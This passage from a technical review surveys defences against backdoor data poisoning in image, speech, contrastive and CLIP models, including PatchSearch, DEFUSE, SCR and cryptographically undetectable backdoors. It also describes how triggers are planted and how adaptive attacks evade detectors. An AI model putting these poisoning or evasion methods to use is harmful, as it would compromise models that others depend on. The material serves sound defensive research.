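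One way to measure strength without knowing the trigger is to train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear approximation, called a datamodel. It predicts the output on an example z by adding up one weight for each training example in the subset. The weight of example i measures how much including i raises the output on z. For outputs on examples that have a feature, the feature's strength is approximately the average weight of other examples that have it minus the average weight of examples that don't. If adding a picture with a red square raises the output on other such pictures by 0.03 and adding an ordinary picture raises it by 0.01, the strength of the red square is about 0.02.

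The poisoned examples should therefore form a block of unusually large weights in a table with one row and one column for every training example. Finding the best block exactly is computationally intractable, and the defender doesn't know its size. The detector tries several sizes and starts 1,000 searches for each size from random selections of examples. Each search swaps examples in and out as long as this improves the total of the weights in the block. Examples that often end up in the final blocks get high scores.

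Khaddaj and colleagues tried this on eight versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small networks for each. They first checked the assumption using the true list of poisoned examples. Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven cases, but only 0.61 in the eighth. That dataset contained so much poison that the backdoor worked fully after training on a random half of it, so adding one more poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was zero. Training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50% raised the AUC to 0.99. A real defender wouldn't have the true list, so they couldn't find the problem this way.

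The search itself had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96. The team removed the tenth of the data with the highest scores, or a fifth in the case with the most poison, and retrained. The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, counting the true label as correct, so higher is better:

| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
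| Wrong labels, 1 | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 20.2 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Wrong labels, 2 | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | – | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Wrong labels, 3 | 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 45.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Wrong labels, 4 | 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | – | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 5 | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 6 | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 51.2 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Correct labels, 7 | 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 77.0 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
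| Correct labels, 8 | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

The ratios for correct labels are probably shares of the target class, since 10% of CIFAR-10 would be every image in one class.

The new detector was the only one that worked in all eight cases. ISPL, which assumes that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, did slightly better in six of them but much worse in the last, where the labels were correct. Khaddaj and colleagues had expected ISPL to struggle with this kind of attack. Their detector lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points and takes far too much computation for routine use. They didn't test it against Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch, which are designed to weaken the link between the trigger and its label. Making the trigger weak enough to escape detection should also make the backdoor less effective, but these experiments don't measure how effective it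 could still be.

### Other detectors against adaptive attacks

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch failed against GSSD because its encoder trains without the labels that both attacks use to shape a classifier's features. Detectors that use label-free features don't have to assume that poison separates from the target class, but they do assume that poison usually stays near its true class and that its label is wrong. The cats with hats violate the second assumption because they belong among the other cats and are correctly labeled "cat". Loud triggers can violate the first, as the recordings with a loud clap did. Self-supervised detectors therefore avoid attacks that shape features through labels, but they are not general detectors.

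A trusted sample also seems to help. Yang and colleagues included Adap-Blend in their comparison of SCR with eight other detectors, at a poisoning rate of 1% on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The true positive rates, in percent, were:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 90.4 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| SCAn | wrong class | wrong class | wrong class |
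| Beatrix | 40.8 | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.0 | 78.6 | 29.3 |
| AGPD | 97.0 | 94.2 | 97.7 |
| Confusion training | 0.0 | 98.6 | 85.0 |
| FLARE | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 83.4 | 17.2 | 56.0 |
| SCR | 98.6 | 99.8 | 98.7 |

SCR flagged at most 3.6% of clean images in these tests. AGPD caught nearly as much poison but flagged a third of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. SPECTRE did far better on CIFAR-10 than in the original Adap-Blend experiments, probably because there was more poison and because Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

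SCR may succeed because the features of poisoned and clean images still differ slightly under Adap-Blend, and subtracting what can be explained using clean images makes the difference easier to see. But Adap-Blend is several years older than SCR, so Yang and colleagues' evaluation also includes a fairer test, an attack designed against SCR itself. Judging from how SCR works, such an attacker would want poisoned images whose features don't share a common shift, but this conflicts with the need to teach the model a single rule.

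Attackers and defenders have continued to adapt to each other. *TED-LaST* (2025) builds on a detector that tracks how an input's representation changes from layer to layer of a network. It warns that attackers can apply the same evasion trick to many kinds of poison and combine several tricks in one attack. *TED++* (2025) draws a narrow tube around the clean examples of each class in every layer and looks for inputs that fall outside it. It reports near-perfect detection with five clean examples per class, and the best results among the detectors compared under adaptive attacks.

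Researchers disagree about whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. Pichler and colleagues want evaluations to favor the attacker, who can study a published defense and adapt to it. In their paper on confusion training, Qi and colleagues argue that the defender has a "home field" advantage, because the attacker loses control once the defender has the data. Both can be right at different times, because an attacker can design poison around every detector that exists today but usually can't change it after delivery. A defender who keeps the dataset can check it again later with better methods.

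### Filtering and robust training

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) shows that, under certain conditions, training a model that backdoors can't affect is nearly the same problem as detecting the poisoned data, so a defender may gain little by skipping detection.

The analysis starts from the spare capacity that makes a backdoor possible. Suppose that every honest example has two features, the second is always 0, and the correct label is the sign of the first feature, x₁. A classifier can then include an extra rule for the second feature, such as using the sign of x₁ + 10x₂, and still give the same answers on all honest data. But if an attacker takes an example with x₁ = −3 and sets its second feature to 1, the sum is 7 and the label changes.

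Manoj and Blum call this room "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still labeling honest data correctly. They prove that a backdoor attack of the kind they study is possible exactly when this capacity, counted over the inputs that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce, is at least 1. For linear classifiers with d features, on honest data that varies in only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s if the attacker can add any pattern. With enough unused dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the data looks like. In some problems, the honest data fills the available space and leaves no room for a backdoor.

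In their main results on defence, Manoj and Blum prove that a solution to either of two tasks, filtering and robust generalization, gives a solution to the other. Filtering means removing enough poisoned examples that adversarial training on the rest produces a robust model. Adversarial training means searching for the worst permitted change to each example and training the model to withstand it. Robust generalization means producing, by any method, a model that no permitted trigger can fool.

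A defender who can filter well can then run adversarial training. Conversely, a defender who can train a robust model also has a good filter. Suppose an image of a frog contains a trigger and is labeled "airplane". A model that no trigger can fool will still classify it as a frog, and the mismatch with the label exposes the example. VIBE can expose poisoned examples in the same way. Robust training therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of detection.

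The proofs assume that the poisoned examples have wrong labels and make up at most a third of the data in one direction of the equivalence and a sixth in the other. They also assume that the defender knows every permitted trigger, though not which one the attacker chose, and can find the model with the lowest worst-case error over those triggers. Knowing every permitted trigger is realistic for small changes to pixel values, but nobody has a complete list that covers hats, warping and claps together. The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only when the search for the best robust model is efficient, as it is for some linear classifiers.

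Within these limits, defenders can also use adversarial training to check a training set. If no model fits the set robustly, they can conclude that something is wrong with the data and inspect it. In Manoj and Blum's experiments on handwritten digits, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, and models with a low robust training loss resisted the backdoor. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) presents the same equivalence and recommends that researchers focus on filtering, which is conceptually simpler.

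### Backdoors without poisoned data

A stronger impossibility result applies when the attacker trains the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly.

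One construction adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature and, if it is, changes its answer. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ is computationally infeasible, and seeing inputs that other people have altered doesn't help. An expert who examines the classifier's code might still notice the signature check.

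Another construction is undetectable even to someone who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company trains on exactly the data that the bank supplied, using the correct algorithm, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing this distribution from the correct one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE would therefore fail on such a model, as would any other efficient method that could not solve those problems.

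These results leave open whether poisoned data can be detected. In the random-number construction, all the training data is clean, so there is no poisoned example to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that attacks through the data probably can't be undetectable in their sense, because spectral methods have been successful. Adap-Blend has since shown that an attacker can evade those methods, but evading a few detectors is a much weaker result than evading every efficient one.

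The appropriate defences differ too. The bank could demand proof that the company ran the training correctly and generated its random numbers honestly. The bank could also add noise to several copies of each application and average the model's answers, which blocks the backdoor if the secret alterations are small compared with the noise. Someone who trains their own model on suspect data already controls the algorithm and the random numbers, so the only risk is the data. If they screen that data with a downloaded encoder, they also face the risk that whoever trained the encoder put a backdoor in it.

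## When the detector's own training data are poisoned

A defender who doesn't trust downloaded encoders can train one on the suspect data instead, as several of the self-supervised detectors described earlier do. Their encoders are trained without the label "left", but they can still learn to associate a clap with the sound of the word if the attacker adds claps to genuine recordings of "left". The encoder then has a backdoor too, and the poison has affected the representation that the detector uses to look for it.

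In attacks of this kind, finding poisoned examples in a training set is a different task from recognizing triggered inputs submitted to the trained model. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned example and the triggered input look alike; both might be frogs with a patch. In an attack on a self-supervised encoder, the poisoned example is usually a picture of the target class, such as an airplane with a patch, while the triggered input is still a frog with a patch. Only the frog ends up in the wrong part of feature space, so a detector can do well on one task and badly on the other.

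### How a trigger gets a meaning without labels

An attacker can make an encoder associate a patch with airplanes, without using any labels, by pasting the patch onto pictures of airplanes and publishing them. SimCLR trains the encoder to give two random crops of the same picture similar representations. Sometimes one crop contains little besides the patch while the other contains a wing, so the encoder learns to represent the patch and the wing similarly.

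Two crops that contain the same patch also share a pattern, much as two views of a single picture do, so an encoder that relies on the patch gives all the poisoned pictures similar features. SimCLR pushes the features of different pictures apart, but only within a batch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 256 would contain two or three poisoned pictures on average, so this does little to separate the poisoned pictures from each other. Later, someone trains a simple classifier on the encoder's features using clean, labeled pictures. A frog with the patch has features like those of an airplane, so the classifier labels it an airplane.

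The trigger must not drown out the airplane, or the encoder has nothing to connect it with. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, measured the attack success rate for square patches of different widths:

| Width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
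| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

With ordinary supervised training, success rose to around 100% as the trigger grew and stayed there, because the label did the connecting.

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) argues that earlier attacks were weak because they relied on the trigger and the object happening to occur together. The paper introduces an attack that lays out each poisoned picture to account for random cropping, and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks and resists common defences.

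An attacker could also combine this method with wrong labels. Suppose the attacker adds claps to some genuine recordings of "left", then adds claps to recordings of other words and relabels those "left". If the genuine recordings train the encoder to place clapped clips near "left", the mislabeled clips will have neighbors with the same label, and a neighbor vote will keep them.

### Why defences built for supervised learning do badly

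Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, using only images from the target class. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with SimCLR, 89% with MoCo and 62% with BYOL. For comparison, they ran supervised attacks at the same poisoning rate, mostly with poison that was also correctly labeled, so the differences they found come largely from how the models train.

ABL flags examples whose loss is low early in training. When it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned examples in supervised learning but only 2.4% in contrastive learning. A supervised model can match a poisoned example's label using the trigger alone, whereas a contrastive model also has to learn the airplane in the picture. Li and colleagues found that the contrastive model's loss fell at about the same pace on poisoned pictures as on clean ones.

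Other defenses rely on poison lying apart from clean examples of the target class. Li and colleagues tested this by mixing equal numbers of pictures from every class with the same number of poisoned ones, then finding the nearest neighbors of clean target-class pictures. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of those neighbors were poisoned, roughly as many as came from the target class. They saw similar mixing in four network architectures. When they supplied the class labels to activation clustering, it gave the target class a lower suspicion score than some clean classes. SCAn caught 28% of the poison from one contrastive attack, compared with 63% to 68% from the supervised version of that attack.

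The decoupling defence had no better prospects, because the classifier was about as confident on poisoned pictures as on clean ones, with less variation.

The poison does have one conspicuous property, which is that it forms a much tighter clump than any clean class. This is compatible with the mixing if the clump sits inside the region of the target class. Li and colleagues used DBSCAN to find dense clusters, removed them and retrained:

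| Poisoning rate | Points required for a cluster | Poison removed | Clean pictures removed | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The first setting removed about 5,000 clean pictures to catch 480 poisoned ones. OPTICS, a related algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, caught 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate and removed no clean pictures, but took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds. A dense clump does not prove an attack, since near-duplicates such as the birthday cakes in CC3M could form one too.

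### PatchSearch

An encoder that has learned a backdoor can also help to find the poison. If it responds strongly to a patch, pasting that patch onto unrelated pictures should move them all to the same place. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, built PatchSearch on this idea. It needs neither labels nor trusted data:

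1. Train an encoder on the suspect pictures and sort their features into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. For a given picture, use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the pixels behind a model's output, to find the small square that does most to put the picture in its cluster.
3. Paste this square onto 1,000 other pictures and count how many move to the same cluster. The count is the picture's poison score.
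4. Score two pictures from every cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest top scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. This requires scoring only about 6% of the dataset.
5. Take the squares from the 20 highest-scoring pictures, paste them onto random training pictures, and train a classifier to recognize the result. Remove every training picture that the classifier flags.

Tejankar and colleagues tested it on 127,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, half the pictures in the target class had patches, and at 1%, all of them did.

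| Encoder | Poisoning rate | Poison found | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with BYOL | 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 42.0% | 0.7% |
| ViT-B with MoCo-v3 | 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| ViT-B with MoCo-v3 | 1.0% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 51.2% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. On a dataset without poison, PatchSearch still removed about 6,000 pictures, or 5%. Another defence, which trains a new encoder on trusted data, reached 44.6% accuracy even when a quarter of the data was trusted, compared with 49.4% for PatchSearch.

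PatchSearch depends on the encoder learning the backdoor well. In a ResNet-18 trained with MoCo-v2, the attack succeeded only 14% of the time, and the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poison. Tejankar and colleagues therefore searched with a ViT-B, which learned the backdoor more strongly, and then trained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data, which reduced attack success to 0.8%. They trained the search encoder without i-CutMix, a method that pastes pieces of other pictures into each training picture, because it weakens the backdoor and so makes the poison harder to find. On the ViT-B, i-CutMix cut attack success from 34.5% to 4.9% without identifying any poison.

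The method assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the object in the image. An attack like CTRL, which changes the frequencies of the whole image, leaves no such patch to cut out.

### Turning features back into pictures

*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) looks for a mismatch between a picture and its features, a method that doesn't depend on the shape of the trigger. If a backdoor gives a cat the features of an airplane, a decoder that turns features back into pictures should produce something unlike the cat. The features alone don't contain enough information for a good reconstruction, so the decoder also receives a few small pieces of the original. DeDe hides 90% of the picture during training and 99% during testing, which forces the decoder to rely more on the features. It flags a picture if the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction is more than 1.5 times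 the training average.

This detector mainly finds inputs that contain triggers. When half the test inputs had triggers, its AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0 for five attacks, and the results were similar when only 1% had them. The decoder can train on lightly poisoned data or on a different public dataset, though using a different dataset lowered the AUC for one attack from 0.93 to 0.80. For the CTRL attack, Hou and colleagues changed the share of hidden pixels and added random noise to the training features, which a defender who doesn't know the attack wouldn't know to do.

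Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, replace the small decoder with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, and fine-tune it to draw pictures from the suspect encoder's features. They also stop comparing pixels, because two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. With x as the original, x̂ as the reconstruction and φ as the features from DINOv2, the score is

s(x) = φ(x) · φ(x̂) / ( ‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x̂)‖ )

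A low score means that the two pictures show different things. The main results are areas under the precision–recall curve, which equal the average precision over all levels of recall (the share of triggered inputs found). DEFUSE got between 0.81 and 0.96 on seven attacks, while DeDe got between 0.46 and 0.73. Random guessing would apparently give about 0.5. Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's low results to the larger pictures in their test, but Hou and colleagues had reported perfect detection of one of the same attacks on CLIP, whose inputs are just as large. Some of the inputs in Hou and colleagues' test, however, were small pictures enlarged to fit, which are probably easier to reconstruct.

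The density-based detector that Huang, Erfani and colleagues proposed for CLIP scored 0.96 on the attack with false captions, but only 0.47 to 0.52 on three poisoning attacks without captions. It looks for isolated points, but the poison that Li and colleagues studied forms a dense cluster.

Chen and colleagues also used DEFUSE to filter training data with 1% poison, allowing it to remove at most 10% of the pictures. Two of the attacks in this test work purely by poisoning data:

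| | Patch on pictures of the target class | Patch on pictures with false captions |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs found at test time | 85.2% | 98.0% |
| Poisoned training pictures found | 43.8% | 92.6% |
| Attack success without a defence | 51.2% | 95.2% |
| Attack success after filtering | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| Attack success after filtering with an added classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The limit on removals explains some of the drop from 85.2% to 43.8%. The rest probably comes from the lack of a mismatch. The target class was the lorikeet, a parrot, and a poisoned training picture shows a lorikeet with a patch. If the encoder represents it as a lorikeet, the generator draws a lorikeet, which matches the picture. In the other attack, the false caption pulls the picture's features toward a banana, so the poisoned training pictures do have a mismatch.

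The added classifier is a version of the last step of PatchSearch, and it brought DEFUSE's recall close to 100% on both attacks. Chen and colleagues trained it with 10,000 clean pictures, which the original PatchSearch did not need. PatchSearch with the same classifier caught 98.3% of the patched lorikeets but only 26.9% of the pictures with false captions, so DEFUSE's advantage is that it finds enough falsely captioned pictures for the classifier to learn from.

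An attacker can add small pixel changes that raise the DEFUSE score of triggered inputs. This attack lowered the AUC to 0.78, and adding random noise to the pictures brought it back to 0.90.

### Attacks on the clusters themselves

PatchSearch and the speech detector of Thebaud and colleagues both assume that clusters reflect what the examples contain. Deep contrastive clustering trains the encoder and the clusters together. One part of its loss pulls two views of a picture together, and another puts both views in the same cluster. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, argue that both parts strengthen the effect of a trigger visible in both views, because the trigger draws pictures together and the clustering loss then makes the group permanent.

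They put a different patch on pictures of each class and tested the model on pictures with the wrong class's patch. On ImageNet-10, an untampered model grouped 89.5% of pictures correctly, and adding patches at test time lowered that only to 89.0%. With 10% of the training set poisoned, accuracy was 88.4% on clean pictures and 73.3% on patched ones. On STL-10, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 10.4%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. A patch 50 pixels wide did more damage than one of 40 or 60, in line with the pattern Li and colleagues found.

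The attack needs a lot of poisoned data. The lowest rate tested was 5%, far above the 0.5% at which a backdoor worked in the PatchSearch experiments. The attacker also had to know each picture's class to choose its patch. Zhou and colleagues did not test any detector of poisoned examples. They repair the model by training it to imitate a clean one on a hand-checked tenth of the data, which raised accuracy on patched ImageNet-10 pictures from 73.3% to 85.8%. This repair requires a clean model, which the defender could use instead.

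### Autoencoders that learn the anomalies

The problem is simpler for a detector based on reconstruction error, which fails if its model trains enough on the bad examples. In *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024) measured this for six unsupervised detectors of malicious network traffic. They added known attack traffic to training data that should have been entirely benign. They left the features of the attack traffic unchanged, so it contained no backdoors and was not designed to fool a detector.

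The table gives F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent. KDDCUP is an old dataset of simulated traffic in which attacks are easy to spot, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is newer and harder.

| Detector | What it scores | KDDCUP, clean | KDDCUP, 12% bad | IDS2018, clean | IDS2018, 12% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 93.8 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 23.4 |
| DAGMM | Density of latent vectors and errors | 93.8 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 15.9 |
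| DSEBM | Energy | 96.7 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| ALAD | Reconstruction by an adversarially trained generator | 94.7 | 82.6 | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| NeuTraLAD | Contrastive loss | 93.7 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| DUAD | Reconstruction error, with repeated cleaning | 96.8 | 91.3 | 57.3 | 43.3 |

NeuTraLAD, the only one of the six detectors that learns by self-supervision, was the best on clean IDS2018 data but among the worst after contamination. The scores overstate how well all six would perform without labels, because Nkashama and colleagues used labeled traffic to choose the thresholds.

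DUAD regularly clusters its training data, keeps the clusters with low variance and continues training on those. On a third dataset, NSL-KDD, this kept its score at 92.6 with 5% contamination. At 12% the score fell to 78.7, below the 81.3 of the plain autoencoder. Nkashama and colleagues did better there by adding a term to the autoencoder's loss,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

which draws every latent vector z toward a learned center c. On NSL-KDD the score then fell only from 92.4 to 91.8, but on IDS2018 it still fell from 63.0 to 42.0.

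Detectors based on reconstruction error fail when the model learns too much about the poison in its training data, but some other generative detectors work only if the model learns about the poison. Mehlman and colleagues trained their VAE on poisoned speech and needed it to encode the difference between the clean and poisoned clips, just as PatchSearch needs its encoder to learn the trigger. Such detectors fail when the model learns too little about the poison.

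### Training an encoder or borrowing one

A frozen encoder trained elsewhere avoids the problem because the suspect dataset can't change it, and GSSD used frozen CLIP features to stop three attacks. But the defender then depends on the encoder's own training data, which they usually can't inspect. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) points out that many defences for encoders need the original training data, which makes them impractical for anyone who downloaded the model, and proposes a test-time detector that needs no extra data or training. Adapting an encoder to a new task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Li and colleagues poisoned a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100 and reused it for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 53.3% on clean images and 18.1% on images containing the trigger.

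A backdoor in a borrowed encoder hides the poison in a dataset only if both use a similar trigger. Two unrelated attackers are unlikely to choose the same one, but a single attacker who spreads poisoned pictures across the web could poison both the encoder's training set and the defender's. The encoder must also represent the defender's kind of data well, and DEFUSE's results on this are somewhat encouraging. After fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, it detected triggered chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.90, and triggered skin images and aerial photographs with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98.

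Training a second architecture on the same data helped PatchSearch, but only because the ViT-B learned the backdoor better. Both networks learn from the same poisoned data, so the second isn't an independent check. The defender also has to guess which architecture will be more vulnerable and do another training run.

When cleaning is repeated, the result depends on the first pass. If that pass removes most of the poison, the next model trains on cleaner data. If it keeps the poison and discards unusual clean examples, the next model trains on a higher share of poison than before. This may have happened to DUAD on NSL-KDD.

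A defender learns more by comparing a suspect encoder with a borrowed one than by using either alone. If the suspect encoder places a frog with a patch among airplanes and the borrowed encoder places it among frogs, the disagreement exposes the backdoor. DEFUSE makes roughly this comparison. Both encoders will probably place an airplane with a patch among airplanes, where it belongs. The defender then has to look for the trigger itself, either by finding the dense cluster it creates or by pasting parts of the picture onto other pictures and checking whether their representations move.

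## Rare poison, false alarms and cost

A filter can catch nearly all the poison even when most of the examples it flags are clean. In the main speech experiment by Thebaud and colleagues, the full DINO filter removed 5,392 of the 5,407 poisoned clips and 4,406 of the 80,104 clean ones, a precision of about 55%.

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 230 of those pairs are poisoned. A filter that discards the most suspicious 10% removes 230,000 pairs, so even if it catches all 230 poisoned ones, its precision is only 0.1%.

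Most of the difference comes from the rarity of the poison. If π is the poisoning rate, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × T / F

For the speech filter, T / F is about 18 and π / (1 − π) is about 0.067, so the filter discards about 1.2 poisoned clips for every clean one. If the poisoning rate were 0.01% and T and F stayed the same, it would discard about 550 clean clips for every poisoned one.

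### Why a high AUC is not enough

The local outlier score SLOF had an AUC of 99.86% for the patch attack on CLIP. AUC compares one poisoned example with one clean example, so it doesn't depend on the number of each. The remaining 0.14% is the average share of clean pairs that score higher than a poisoned pair. In a set of 2.3 million pairs, that is about 3,200 clean pairs, or 14 times the number of poisoned pairs.

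At the threshold that catches 95% of the poison, SLOF flags 0.25% of the clean pairs. It therefore flags about 219 poisoned pairs and 5,750 clean ones, a precision of 3.7%. To reach 50% precision while catching all the poison, the detector could flag only one clean pair in 10,000. SCR, the detector that uses trusted examples, has come close to this on a smaller dataset. In one test by Yang and colleagues, it found all 50 poisoned images among 50,000 and flagged about 55 clean ones.

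Low precision matters most if someone has to check the flagged examples. At five seconds each, checking 230,000 pairs would take about 320 hours. If nobody checks them and data is plentiful, discarding a tenth of the data can be reasonable. When Huang and colleagues did this, CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on seven datasets changed by at most about one percentage point, and it sometimes rose.

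In a second test, simple classifiers trained on CLIP's features gave a less reassuring result. Their accuracy, again averaged over the seven datasets, fell by at most 1.1 points for seven of the eight attacks, but by 3.1 points for an attack with three triggers and one target. Under that attack, accuracy on photographs of food fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. Each attack apparently had only one training run, so some of the drop may be chance, but zero-shot accuracy alone would not have shown it.

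Such a filter would remove too many scans for a hospital that has only a few hundred of a rare disease. Each lost scan is hard to replace, and the unusual ones may be the most useful.

### When rarity helps and when it hurts

Attackers on the web have a financial reason to keep the poisoning rate low. Huang and colleagues cite estimates that buying expired domains to poison 0.01% of a web dataset costs about $10, and that poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000. Other accounts put the cost of poisoning 0.01% at $60.

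Low poisoning rates are a problem for methods that look for a second cluster, because a few poisoned examples may not form one. The VAE detector for speech, for instance, missed the target class when it contained only about 30 poisoned clips. Local outlier scores can instead fail when poison is plentiful. A defender can correct for this by using more neighbors or smaller batches, but cluster-based methods have no equivalent remedy, because the defender can't increase the number of poisoned examples.

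Class sizes also matter. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, removed images from nine of the ten classes of handwritten digits, then added a trigger to some images from these smaller classes and relabeled them as the large class. Activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned images when the large class was twice the size of each of the others, but 31.5% when it was 100 times the size. ASSET, which uses clean examples, fell from 88.1% to 33.3% and flagged 53% of the clean images at the higher ratio. SCALE-UP, which looks for predictions that stay the same when pixel values are multiplied, still caught all the poisoned images but flagged 84% of the clean ones.

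At an imbalance ratio of 200, all three methods flagged almost nothing, whether clean or poisoned. Each small class would have had only about 30 images, so the underlying classifier may have failed rather than the detectors. The attack became more effective as the imbalance grew, even though the number of poisoned images stayed the same.

Published tests tend to use more poison than a careful attacker would. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that poisoning rates of 1% and 5% were the most common. Only about 5% of the papers tested a rate of 0.5%, which is still 50 times the rate in the CLIP example. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports the same problem for detectors that inspect a finished model. It attributes its low detection rates to a deliberately low poisoning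 rate, and notes that the rival methods' original tests used much more poison and gave much better results.

### Choosing a threshold without the poisoning rate

Since the number of poisoned examples is unknown, each detector has to set its threshold some other way. Many of the detectors described so far use an assumed upper limit on the amount of poison, discard a fixed share of the examples, or split the scores into two groups.

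Lin and colleagues set the threshold with clean examples. Their detector, RPP, adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change:

score(x) = average over the noisy copies of maxᵧ | pᵧ(x) − pᵧ(x + noise) |

Here pᵧ is the probability of class y. If noise lowers the probability of "frog" from 0.90 to 0.55, and no other class changes by more, that copy contributes 0.35. A strong trigger keeps the prediction stable, so poisoned images should have low scores. The defender computes the score for a set of clean images, sets a threshold at, say, the 5th percentile, and flags every suspect image at or below it. If the clean images among the suspects come from the same distribution as the clean set, about 5% of them will be false alarms, however much poison there is.

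The number of clean examples limits how low the false positive rate can be set. With n clean examples, the strictest useful threshold is the lowest clean score, and a new clean image falls below it with probability 1/(n + 1). With 300 clean images, that is 0.33%, or about 7,600 false alarms in a set of 2.3 million. A false positive rate of 0.01% would require about 10,000 clean images. SCR avoids this limit by assuming that clean scores follow a bell curve and extrapolating, but that assumption is hardest to check at the far end of the curve.

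A threshold based on clean data limits false alarms but not the number of poisoned examples that remain, and a few dozen can be enough for an attack. The defender can't measure attack success without the trigger, but can measure accuracy on clean data. A practical rule is therefore to try several thresholds and remove as much data as possible while keeping accuracy acceptable. Huang and colleagues suggest adjusting the CLIP filter this way.

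### Filters on clean datasets

Most datasets that a defender screens are presumably clean, yet most of the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed don't discuss what a defence does when there is no attack. Pichler and colleagues had also pointed out this gap.

Thebaud and colleagues tested their filter on unpoisoned speech data. It removed 5.45% of the clips, almost exactly the share of clean clips it removed during the main attack, and accuracy fell from 94.56% to 93.76%. The filter discards any clip that DINO places among different words, and DINO places some clean clips there too. The version that filters only one class has to pick a class even when there is no attack target, and it removed 1.39% of the clean dataset, compared with 0.26% of the clean clips during the attack.

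When few datasets are poisoned, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones in tests of whole datasets. If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, and a test catches 95% of poisoned datasets but raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones, only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm from such a test is a good reason to examine the data more closely, but it is not enough evidence to accuse the supplier.

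### Rare but honest examples

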